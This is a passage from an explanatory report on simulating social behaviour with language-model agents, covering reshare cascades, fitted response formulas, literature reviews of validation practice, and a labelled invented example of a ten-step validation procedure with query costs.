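A formula that captures the agents' decisions can also fail to reproduce the simulation's results, because those may depend more on the rest of the simulation. TwinMarket is a simulated stock market whose prices, like real ones, make extreme jumps more often than a bell curve would predict. Itkin's formula captured the traders' habits, such as following trends and copying one another, but the jumps appeared only when trades moved prices more strongly, a setting that questioning the traders could not have revealed.

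### A tipping point by hand

When agents react to their contacts, a small change at the start can decide whether a post reaches a few people or nearly everyone. Take a large random network in which everybody has four contacts and shares a post once two of them have. A randomly chosen fraction ρ of people, the seeds, share it at the start. Let q be the probability that a given contact of yours ends up sharing without any influence from you. That contact is either a seed or has at least two sharers among three other contacts:

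q = ρ + (1 − ρ)(3q² − 2q³)

The expression 3q² − 2q³ is the chance that at least two of the three share. With 10% seeds, starting from q = 0.10 and repeatedly putting each answer back into the right-hand side gives 0.125, 0.139, 0.147 and so on, until the values settle at 0.167. The post then stops spreading after reaching about 22% of people.

With 12% seeds, no value of q below 1 solves the equation. The values rise slowly at first, speed up after passing 0.25, and end at 1, so everyone shares the post. The tipping point between these outcomes is ρ = 1/9, or 11.1%.

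### Predicting a cascade from single decisions

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, looked for such tipping points in networks of 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent's prompt describes a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. It also includes a short political post and the number of accounts the user follows that support it. The agent then decides whether to reshare the post. An agent that declines decides again only when more of its contacts share the post, and it doesn't remember its earlier answer.

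They measured f(m,k), the probability of sharing when m of an agent's k contacts have shared, with 200 queries for each combination. Since an agent decides again at each new exposure, the chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

F(m,k) = 1 − (1 − f(1,k)) × (1 − f(2,k)) × … × (1 − f(m,k))

If we replace the fixed threshold of two contacts with F and allow for different numbers of contacts, we can make a prediction for any network of this kind. The table shows the predicted percentage of seeds at which a post reaches half of the agents.

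| Post | Sparse random network (2 contacts on average) | Denser random network (5) | Network with hubs (about 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | Above 30%, if at all | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

In the full simulations, the tipping points of the four posts ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% on the denser random network and from 5.6% to 14.7% on the network with hubs. The predicted ranges were close, at 5.8–21.1% and 4.4–13.3%.

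The gun post stands out on the sparse network because one sharing contact is often enough. An agent with three contacts, one of whom has shared the post, has an 82% chance of passing it on, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. If everybody had three contacts, each new sharer would expose two others and persuade 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 of them on average, so the post would grow like an epidemic with a reproduction number above 1. The police post's reproduction number would be 0.46. On the actual sparse network, the gun post's reproduction number is 0.79, just low enough that it still needs a small group of seeds.

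Baumann and Starnini point out that the close match is expected, because the full simulation uses the same prompts whose answers they had measured. This makes it more puzzling that the police post and, to a lesser extent, the post about limiting migration spread slightly earlier than predicted.

Simpler curves failed partly because an agent's probability of sharing a post depended on more than the fraction of its contacts who had shared it. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it with a probability of at most 1%. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. A single curve based on the fraction, averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts, missed the final size of the cascade by an average of 14% of the population. Applying the response of agents with 155 contacts to everyone was even less accurate. It predicted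 that every post would take off from 0.5% seeds if the response depended on the fraction of contacts who had shared, and that hardly any post would spread if it depended on the number.

Measuring the response in full took about two million queries per post, mostly for the hubs, while a newspaper figure needs only a few hundred. Nobody in the random networks had more than 18 contacts, so those networks need only 171 combinations of m and k, or 34,200 queries. One full run on the denser random network needs at most about 5,000 queries, so after about seven runs, measuring the curve takes fewer queries than using the language model for every run.

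### Comparing the curve with people

If a formula gives the same epidemic as the agents, it captures what the language model contributes to that epidemic, which in the example above is the values of a and b. Researchers can then test a claim of realism much more easily, by comparing the agents' response with people's response instead of comparing two infection curves.

Suppose a survey shows that people react half as strongly as the agents, so b is 1 instead of 2. Both populations might produce waves. But with R0 = 3 and nobody immune, caution would stop the growth among agents when 1.85% of the town fell ill in a day, and among people only at 3.7%, so a hospital that planned for the agents' epidemic could run out of beds.

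Some human data exist for such a comparison. *Data informed epidemiological-behavioural modelling* (2024) builds an epidemic model from a worldwide dataset of how people behaved during COVID-19. *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* (2025) estimates how strongly the public responded from outbreak records, and notes that most earlier studies of behavioural change did not fit their models to data. Direct measurements of behaviour are the better standard, because errors elsewhere in the epidemic model can distort an estimate based on infections.

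For sharing posts, the comparison with real users already casts some doubt on how realistic the agents are. Baumann and Starnini's agents share a post once a large enough fraction of their contacts have shared it, and this fraction is smaller for agents with more contacts. Baumann and Starnini cite a study of Skype users in which the fraction appeared not to depend on the number of contacts. They also cite studies of Twitter in which highly connected users were less likely to share any given message because so many other messages competed for their attention. The simulation leaves out this competition, since the agents see one post at a time.

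Where researchers have measured how people respond, a modeller can put that response curve straight into the simulation and leave out the language model. The language model is most useful where no such measurements exist, but the curve it produces is also hardest to check there.

### Memory, conversation and new situations

The argument against fitted formulas is that they leave out the abilities that led researchers to use language models, and memory is the clearest example. With three levels of symptoms and ten levels of case news, an agent without memory can face 30 situations. An agent that remembers five days can face 30⁵, or about 24 million. *Indirect tipping* (2026) stores the language model's probabilities for every possible memory state, which is feasible only when memories are short and simple. If an agent's memory consists of written notes, its possible memory states can't all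 be listed.

Itkin gave DeepSeek histories of past interactions and measured how its attitude changed after a new one. Together, the earlier interactions had 47% as much weight as the current one, and almost all of that came from the most recent few. For that task, a formula with a few past values as inputs could be enough.

A formula can also approximate how agents' opinions change in conversation. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents, usually 32, exchange written messages about mathematics problems and political statements for eight rounds. They then fitted a logistic formula that uses each agent's personal leaning and the opinions of its friendly and unfriendly contacts, but ignores the messages' wording. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, the formula scored 75–86% when predicting an agent's next opinion and 61–77% when predicting its later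 opinions from the starting ones alone.

The formula was better at predicting groups. It predicted the shares of groups that reached agreement, stayed split or changed sides to within 3 to 5 percentage points on average, although it overestimated how many individuals kept changing their minds. But each message contained only a position and one supporting reason. A formula that counts opinions would be of little use for studying which correction of a rumour persuades people, because such a study tests the wording.

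New situations are a more serious problem. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, studied language-model agents placed on a circle. Each agent reads the others' positions and decides whether to move forward, move back or stay. They fitted three formulas, one for each way of describing the positions, and all three passed a test on held-out inputs. Yet for two of them, the training data did not adequately cover the situations that interacting agents reached. The third predicted that agents would stay in some situations where the agents actually moved. After a correction, its predictions for 44 new runs improved on average, but not on every measure.

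The same thing can happen in an epidemic if researchers fit a curve to mild outbreaks and the simulated outbreak turns severe. A curve is also specific to one prompt. When Ezaki and colleagues added irrelevant text to a prompt and left its numbers unchanged, an average of 41% of the probability shifted from one action to another.

Mao and colleagues make the strongest case for keeping the language model. People's responses to an epidemic depend on what the restrictions are and how long they last, as well as on money, caring for relatives and fatigue. A formula needs a term for each influence and for the ways they combine. A curve based on case numbers has no input for school closures, but a prompt can describe them, which makes prompts better suited to policies that nobody has tried.

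However, a language model can't respond to information missing from its prompt, such as the upcoming lockdown that made GABLE's forecasts inaccurate. A sensible compromise is to simulate the population with a formula and query the language model again whenever there is a new policy or a case number outside the tested range. This still avoids most of the language-model calls, but the new answers need to be checked against data from real people as much as the old ones did.

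## What reviews of the field find, and how to validate a simulation step by step

Many studies include no comparison with real people. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 simulations and found that 15 had only subjective support, such as a judgement that the agents seemed believable. They argue that language models often worsen the old problems of agent-based modelling. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more optimistic. They think researchers can overcome the known faults and can already use simulated people for exploratory work.

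### How researchers checked 35 simulations

Larooij and Törnberg found 209 papers in a March 2025 search of a bibliographic database and followed up the reference lists of the relevant ones. They kept 35 studies in which several language-model agents influence one another and the goal is to reproduce human social behaviour. These include Dewberry Hollow, Smallville, S³ and OASIS.

| Main method of validation | Studies |
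|---|---|
| Resemblance to a well-known social pattern | 14 |
| Judgement by experts, crowdworkers or language models | 12 |
| Comparison with human data | 12 |
| Comparison with earlier models | 1 |
| Internal consistency | 1 |
| Other | 1 |

The numbers add up to more than 35 because some studies have more than one main method. Subjective methods were the main test in 22 studies. At worst, researchers asked a language model whether a language model's output was believable. Some work has found that language models rate such output about as well as people do. In their preprint, Larooij and Törnberg took this as an argument against human raters, who are often poor at recognising AI-written text, rather than for using language models.

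The most common validation method was to check whether the results resembled a well-known pattern, and this method is especially vulnerable to training-data leakage. The language model was probably trained on research describing the pattern, so its agents may be repeating a published finding. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends a simulation of social conventions against this objection, but accepts that contamination is an important problem for such work.

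Even an objective comparison can test the wrong thing. Researchers who simulate a social media platform usually want to know how its algorithm affects people, but many check whether the agents' posts read like human posts. Unless the algorithm responds to writing style, this check provides little evidence about those effects. Larooij and Törnberg therefore ask for a test that matches the purpose of the model, evidence from human data, and results from more than one run. Most of the 35 studies reported a single run.

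One person classified all the studies, and the counts cover only about the first two years of the field. The field has since grown quickly. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 and got 4,200 results for that year alone. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) still criticises much of the literature for presenting a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism, with little information about variation between runs and few explicit baselines.

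### Do language models make the old problems worse?

Agent-based modellers have traditionally made simulations credible either by fitting them carefully to data or by keeping them so simple that anyone could see why a pattern arose, as in Schelling's model of segregation. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make both harder. Nearly all the studies they reviewed "calibrated" their agents only by adjusting prompts, and language models are too opaque to keep a simulation that simple.

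Cost also discourages repetition. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of 100 agents that each interact 10 times per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 model calls. At OpenAI's lowest price in June 2025, one run cost $5. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, cost $5,000. With the more capable GPT-4.1 a run cost $100, so the same 1,000 runs would cost $100,000. (Larooij and Törnberg write half a million, apparently by mistake.)

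They argue that language models worsen validation, but they did not measure this, since they did not count how researchers had validated older simulations. They also report one improvement, which is that roughly half of the 35 studies included an objective comparison with outside data, while researchers often defended older models with informal arguments about plausibility. The objection about simplicity is harder to answer, although a fitted formula can make at least some agents' decisions easier to understand.

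### The case for optimism

Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that compared language models with human participants. They identify five faults: answers that vary too little, errors about particular groups, answers skewed toward pleasing the user, poor performance in unfamiliar situations, and "alienness", or reaching humanlike answers by non-humanlike means. They consider all five tractable. For example, including interviews in the prompt can add variety, and asking a model to predict a person's answer as an expert would, instead of playing that person, may reduce the skew toward pleasing the user.

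Their strongest evidence comes from Hewitt and colleagues (2024), who asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments. After adjustment for sampling error, the predicted and real effects correlated at 0.91. Anthis and colleagues say this means GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation, but a correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83%. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data, the adjusted correlation was 0.94. Laypeople's predictions correlated at 0.84, GPT-3.5's at 0.82, and those of two versions of GPT-3 at 0.25 and −0.09. GPT-4 did much worse at predicting field experiments and differences between demographic groups.

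They also cite a study of attitudes to COVID-19 by Kozlowski and colleagues (2024), which used a version of GPT-3 whose training data ended in October 2019. When asked to speak as American liberals and conservatives, the model produced the positions that the two groups later took on masks, lockdowns and vaccine mandates. These positions could not have been in its training data, so it must have inferred them from earlier politics. In a test by Brand and colleagues (2024), however, language models poorly predicted how much people would pay for new products such as toothpaste in unusual flavours.

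Anthis and colleagues conclude that researchers can cautiously use simulated people for pilot studies and exploring ideas, where a false lead does relatively little harm. They also urge researchers to publicly register predictions, alongside forecasts by human experts, before collecting human data. They had not yet seen anyone do this.

### Where the two sides really differ

Larooij and Törnberg also recommend generative simulations as exploratory tools for early theorising, so the two groups of researchers agree about present use more than their papers' titles suggest. The two papers cover mostly different research. Anthis and colleagues concentrate on simulating people who answer alone, as in a survey, while Larooij and Törnberg excluded such studies, including the one that built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans.

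Researchers disagree about whether success in simulating individuals will carry over to groups. Anthis and colleagues expect complex simulations to depend on simulating each person's response in isolation. Accurate individuals would help, but they are not enough. When Zheng and colleagues repeated group experiments with eight language models, all eight were better at predicting an effect than at producing it as interacting agents.

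The papers also have different standards for success. Anthis and colleagues want data accurate enough to use as if they came from human participants, and better models may well provide that. Larooij and Törnberg want a simulation to capture the social mechanism, and a more accurate model is not necessarily easier to understand. How much validation a simulation needs therefore depends on its use. A health department that only needs to know next week's admissions can use an opaque model if its forecasts are good, but a researcher who wants to explain why admissions rose needs a model they can understand.

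### Ten steps

The following procedure combines the demands of both papers with good practice from other studies:

1. State the claim and its intended use.
2. Choose several patterns to match, from single decisions to group outcomes.
3. Decide how large an error would count as failure.
4. Name a simpler model that the simulation has to beat.
5. Separate the data for calibration from the data for testing.
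6. Check whether the language model could already know the outcome.
7. Repeat the runs with different random seeds, wordings and language models.
8. Compare the agents' individual decisions with people's.
9. Test an intervention whose effect on people someone has already measured.
10. Publish the prompts, model versions and raw answers.

This invented example, with made-up numbers, shows how the steps work. A town's health department wants to publish corrections of false medical rumours on a local social network. Each correction takes six hours to write and approve. The department will hire staff for this only if a correction would usually appear before a rumour reaches half of its total shares.

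A research team builds a simulation with 2,000 agents, one for each user. When a rumour reaches an agent, the program gives the language model the user's profile, the post, and the number of accounts the user follows that have shared it (one, two, or at least three). The model returns the probability that the user shares the rumour, and the program uses that probability to decide at random whether the agent shares it.

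### Decisions before the first run

The team claims its simulation can predict when a rumour will reach half its total shares and how much a correction reduces sharing. The intended use is policy advice. Writing this down shows that predicting total shares would not be enough, because one rumour with 400 shares may last a few hours and another may last days.

The team therefore chooses four patterns: total shares, the time until half of them have happened (the "half-time"), the delay before an individual user shares, and the effect of a correction. *Model Capacity Frontier* gives a real example of why several patterns are necessary. Its simulation of some 12,000 people leaving a university ceremony had to match video recordings from two years on three patterns: how many people were in an area at each moment, where they were, and which way they walked. For each pattern, the researchers used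 the larger of the two years' errors. Adding a language model to a conventional crowd model improved the walking directions but made the other two patterns less accurate until the researchers redesigned it, so a study that measured only direction would have reported the first design as a success.

Next, the team decides how large an error would count as failure. The department could speed up its approvals by two hours, so an average error of more than two hours in the half-time would be a failure. For total shares, the limit is 80, a fifth of the usual number. Setting the limits now prevents the team from choosing them to suit the results.

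The team picks two baselines. One predicts that every new rumour will behave like the average of earlier ones. The other is an independent cascade model that uses a single fitted probability of sharing and draws each user's delay from the recorded delays. *POSIM* (2026) includes a real example of a similar baseline, in which agents choose actions without a language model, using probabilities based on past behaviour.

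### Tuning, leakage and the test

The network has records of eight rumours. The team uses the four oldest for calibration and keeps the four newest for testing. Splitting them by date imitates the real task, which is to predict future rumours.

At first, the agents share too much. The average calibration rumour has 1,140 simulated shares, compared with 400 in the record. The team multiplies every probability by the same number and tries several values for it. At 0.35, the simulated average is 404. The team had one adjustable number and one target, so this close fit is not evidence of realism. With only a few runs per value, the best-looking multiplier may also fit partly by chance, so the team repeats the chosen setting with new random seeds.

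The four test rumours began after the language model's training data ended. This is the safest protection against leakage, and Kozlowski and colleagues achieved the same by using an old model. Searching the training data for exact copies of a test item, where possible, is less reliable because paraphrased or translated copies can escape the search and still inflate scores (*When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, 2026). The team also changes the names and places in the rumour posts, much as the masked prompts did in the French hospital forecasts. The average error in total shares rises only from 45 to 49, so recognition does not seem to explain the result.

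The test gives the following results:

| | Rumour A | Rumour B | Rumour C | Rumour D | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total shares** | | | | | |
| Recorded | 320 | 450 | 280 | 550 | |
| Language-model agents | 350 | 400 | 330 | 500 | 45 |
| Independent cascade | 370 | 390 | 310 | 480 | 52.5 |
| Average of earlier rumours | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| **Half-time, in hours** | | | | | |
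| Recorded | 8 | 10 | 7 | 11 | |
| Language-model agents | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Independent cascade | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 1.0 |
| Average of earlier rumours | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1.5 |

The agents' error in total shares is well within the limit of 80. They come closer than the independent cascade on three of the four rumours, but if the two methods were equally good, the agents would still do at least this well 31% of the time. The agents fail on timing, with an average error of 5.5 hours against a limit of two, and both baselines do much better.

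The failure would change the department's decision. In the simulation, half of the shares happen within three or four hours, so a correction after six hours comes too late. In the real data, half of the shares take between 7 and 11 hours, so the correction would arrive in time. A team that had checked only total shares would have advised against a service that meets the department's own condition.

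### Comparing the spread across runs with the error

Each simulated figure in the table is an average of 20 runs with different random seeds. For rumour C, total shares have a mean of 330 and a standard deviation of 60, so the standard error of the mean is 60/√20, or about 13. This measures how precisely the team knows the simulation's own average, not how close that average is to the real figure. With 2,000 runs the standard error would fall to 1.3, but the simulated average could still be about 50 shares too high.

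The recorded rumour also happened only once, and with different luck it might have spread further. A fairer question is whether the real value could pass for one more run of the simulation. If y is the recorded value, and n runs have mean m and standard deviation s, the team can calculate

z = (y − m) / ( s × √(1 + 1/n) )

For total shares, z = (280 − 330) / (60 × √1.05) = −0.8. A difference this size is common, so the error could be due to chance. For the half-time, the 20 runs have a mean of 3 hours and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives z = (7 − 3) / (0.5 × √1.05) = 7.8. If the runs roughly follow a bell curve, z values beyond about 2 in either direction are rare, so chance can't reasonably explain this error. The simulation is wrong about timing, and running it more times won't correct that.

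A simulation can have a small z and still predict poorly. If total shares had a standard deviation of 300, almost any recorded value would pass, but the prediction would be useless. So the team also has to report the size of the error and the comparison with the baselines. For forecasts with ranges, it can use the weighted interval score.

### Finding the cause

The team next repeats the test with all six combinations of three prompt wordings and two language models. It refits the multiplier for each combination, since a value tuned to one wording would put the others at a disadvantage. The average error in the half-time stays between 4.6 and 6.1 hours, so neither the wording nor the choice between these two models explains the failure.

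The agents' individual behaviour differs from the record in its timing. In the record, users who share a rumour do so a median of five hours after it reaches their feed, often because they were offline, while the agents decide within the hour. The multiplier changes how likely the agents are to share, but does not make them wait. The independent cascade model does well on timing because it uses the recorded delays.

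Adding those delays to the agents reduces the average error on the same four rumours to 1.1 hours. But the team used these rumours to repair the simulation, so the rumours are now calibration data. The team needs to test the repaired simulation on new rumours before it can claim that the simulation predicts timing.

The last pattern is the effect of a correction. The network once showed a correction to a random half of the users who saw another rumour, and those users shared the rumour 30% less often than the other half. Before running the simulation, the team decides to accept any reduction between 20% and 40%. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recommends finalizing the rest of the simulated world before trying any intervention, so that researchers can't choose settings that produce the effect they hope for. It also requires that the outcome have room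 to rise or fall. If hardly any agents shared the rumour without a correction, even an excellent correction could not reduce sharing by much.

Across the six combinations, the simulated correction reduces sharing by 8% to 55%, and only two results fall within the accepted range. The team could put the measured 30% reduction into the independent cascade, which would then predict both timing and the effect of that correction without a language model. The agents might still be useful for corrections with different wording, since the experiment tested only one. But their reaction to corrections also changed the most with the wording of the prompt, so the department shouldn't rely on it yet.

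### What to publish

To repeat a simulation, other researchers need the exact prompts, the model's full version name, the query dates, the settings, the random seeds and the code. They also need the raw answers, because the company may withdraw the model. With the stored probabilities, they could still rerun the rumour simulation years later.

Sarangi and colleagues recommend linking every run to the hypothesis it was meant to test and recording what the researchers changed and what they kept fixed. This record also preserves the failed versions, which readers need to judge how much the researchers searched before finding a good fit. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) goes further than most studies by publishing a ledger with a row for each number in the article, showing the file and calculation that produced it.

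### Which checks each use needs, and what they cost

Stating the claim, choosing patterns, setting limits, dividing the data and publishing make up five of the ten steps, and none of them needs model queries. Neither do the baselines in the example. For the other steps, the team can greatly reduce the number of queries by storing the model's answers. Each of the 2,000 agents can face only three versions of the prompt for a given rumour, so 6,000 queries provide every probability the program could need. The team can then reuse those answers for extra random seeds, new multipliers and comparisons with individual users.

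| Check in the invented example | Queries |
|---|---|
| Tuning on four rumours | 24,000 |
| Testing on four later rumours | 24,000 |
| Repeating the test with changed names and places | 24,000 |
| Tuning and testing with five more combinations of wording and model | 240,000 |
| Running the known correction, with and without it, in all six combinations | 72,000 |
| **Total** | **384,000** |

At the prices in Larooij and Törnberg's example, and with equally short prompts, all of this would cost about $19 with the cheapest model or $384 with GPT-4.1. Not every use needs the full set:

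| Use | Most important checks | Queries in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Two wordings and two models on one rumour, with several seeds | 24,000 |
| Forecasting | Later test data, a baseline, a failure limit and a leakage check, with one fixed wording and model | 72,000 |
| Explanation | Several patterns, individual decisions and a known intervention, in all six combinations | 216,000 |
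| Policy advice | All ten steps | 384,000 |

Exploration needs the least validation because it produces ideas for others to test, but Ye and colleagues still ask researchers to show that an exploratory result does not depend on a single prompt, seed or model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* openly presents its simulation of the market for AI tests as a source of hypotheses. It keeps costs down by using hand-written rules for the many runs needed for statistics and running the language model far less often.

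A forecaster can use an opaque model, even one whose results are sensitive to the prompt, provided that nothing changes between the test and the forecast. Researchers who want to explain an outcome need good forecasts, but they also need to compare rival mechanisms and check that the agents respond to a change as people do.

Policy advice needs both kinds of evidence because it involves predicting what will happen after a change that nobody has made yet. *SocioVerse2* (2026) presents a simulator that can run two versions of the same society under different policies. It cautions that the difference between them holds only under the model's assumptions, so claims about real effects need outside evidence.

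When agents talk and remember, the possible prompts are too varied for stored answers to cover, so every run needs new queries. One 15-step run of *SocioVerse2* with 19,235 agents takes about 275,000 model calls, even though it groups similar agents. Running twenty seeds for each of six combinations of wording and model would take about 33 million calls. A team that can't make that many calls would do better to simulate fewer agents several times than to run the full population once, as long as it checks that the smaller population doesn't change the result.
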